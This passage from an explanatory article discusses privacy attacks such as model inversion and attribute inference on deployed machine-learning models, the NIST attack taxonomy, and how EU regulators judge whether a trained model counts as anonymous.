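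Industrial datasets often have fewer features than those used in security research, which affects how far the image experiments apply. Attribute inference suits a record with 20 fields better than whole-image reconstruction does.

Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI practitioners, so the sample may overrepresent companies that are more careful or more open than most. The researchers also caution that their study is only a first look at what outsiders can access, and that the real exposure may be larger.

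An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), asked practitioners whether they considered particular threats relevant to their work, and why. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that included having no sensitive data, expecting other threats to be more likely, and not understanding the threat. A low rating can therefore mean either that the danger is small or that the respondent hasn't recognised it. Asking who has access, as the later survey did, avoids much of this problem.

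### How official bodies define a realistic attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, is a classification of attacks that sorts attackers by what they know and can do. A presentation by Vassilev lists the capabilities as control over the training data, model or source code, and the ability to send queries. The classification gives model owners common terms for describing an attacker, but it can't show how likely that attacker is. NIST's page for the document lists a corrected version from April 2025 and a further error noted that June.

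European regulators have to make that judgement because EU data-protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous (EDPB, 2024). The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the model's owner or anyone else.

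According to *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024), the opinion applies this test even to models that were never designed to reveal training data, and requires a case-by-case decision. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *AI development meets GDPR*, adds that the decision should rest on objective factors, including how the owner releases the model.

This standard lies between the informed adversary of privacy theory and the casual customer. An owner can't dismiss SMILE as too expensive, since it requires only \$3.50 and some free software. An owner could argue that the service returns no scores, or that it doesn't name anyone. That argument fails once the weights are public, because the attacker then has full access. It may also be incomplete for a hosted model, since the standard covers means the owner might use, and the owner already has the weights.

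The test covers only people whose data helped to develop the model. It therefore doesn't cover the enrolled faces in the Amazon experiments, unless they were also training data. A company that stores customers' photographs has to protect those photographs anyway. The test also wouldn't cover a warfarin patient outside the training set whose genes an attacker inferred from a general pattern.

"Insignificant" is also a judgement rather than a number, so experimental results don't translate into it directly. A regulator could reach opposite conclusions about the same attack depending on whether the standard judge or Gemini scored it. The conclusion can also change quickly as methods improve. At Amazon's strictest setting, the 2024 attack had a success rate of 0.3%, and two years later a newer attack reached 92.8% with the same number of queries per face.
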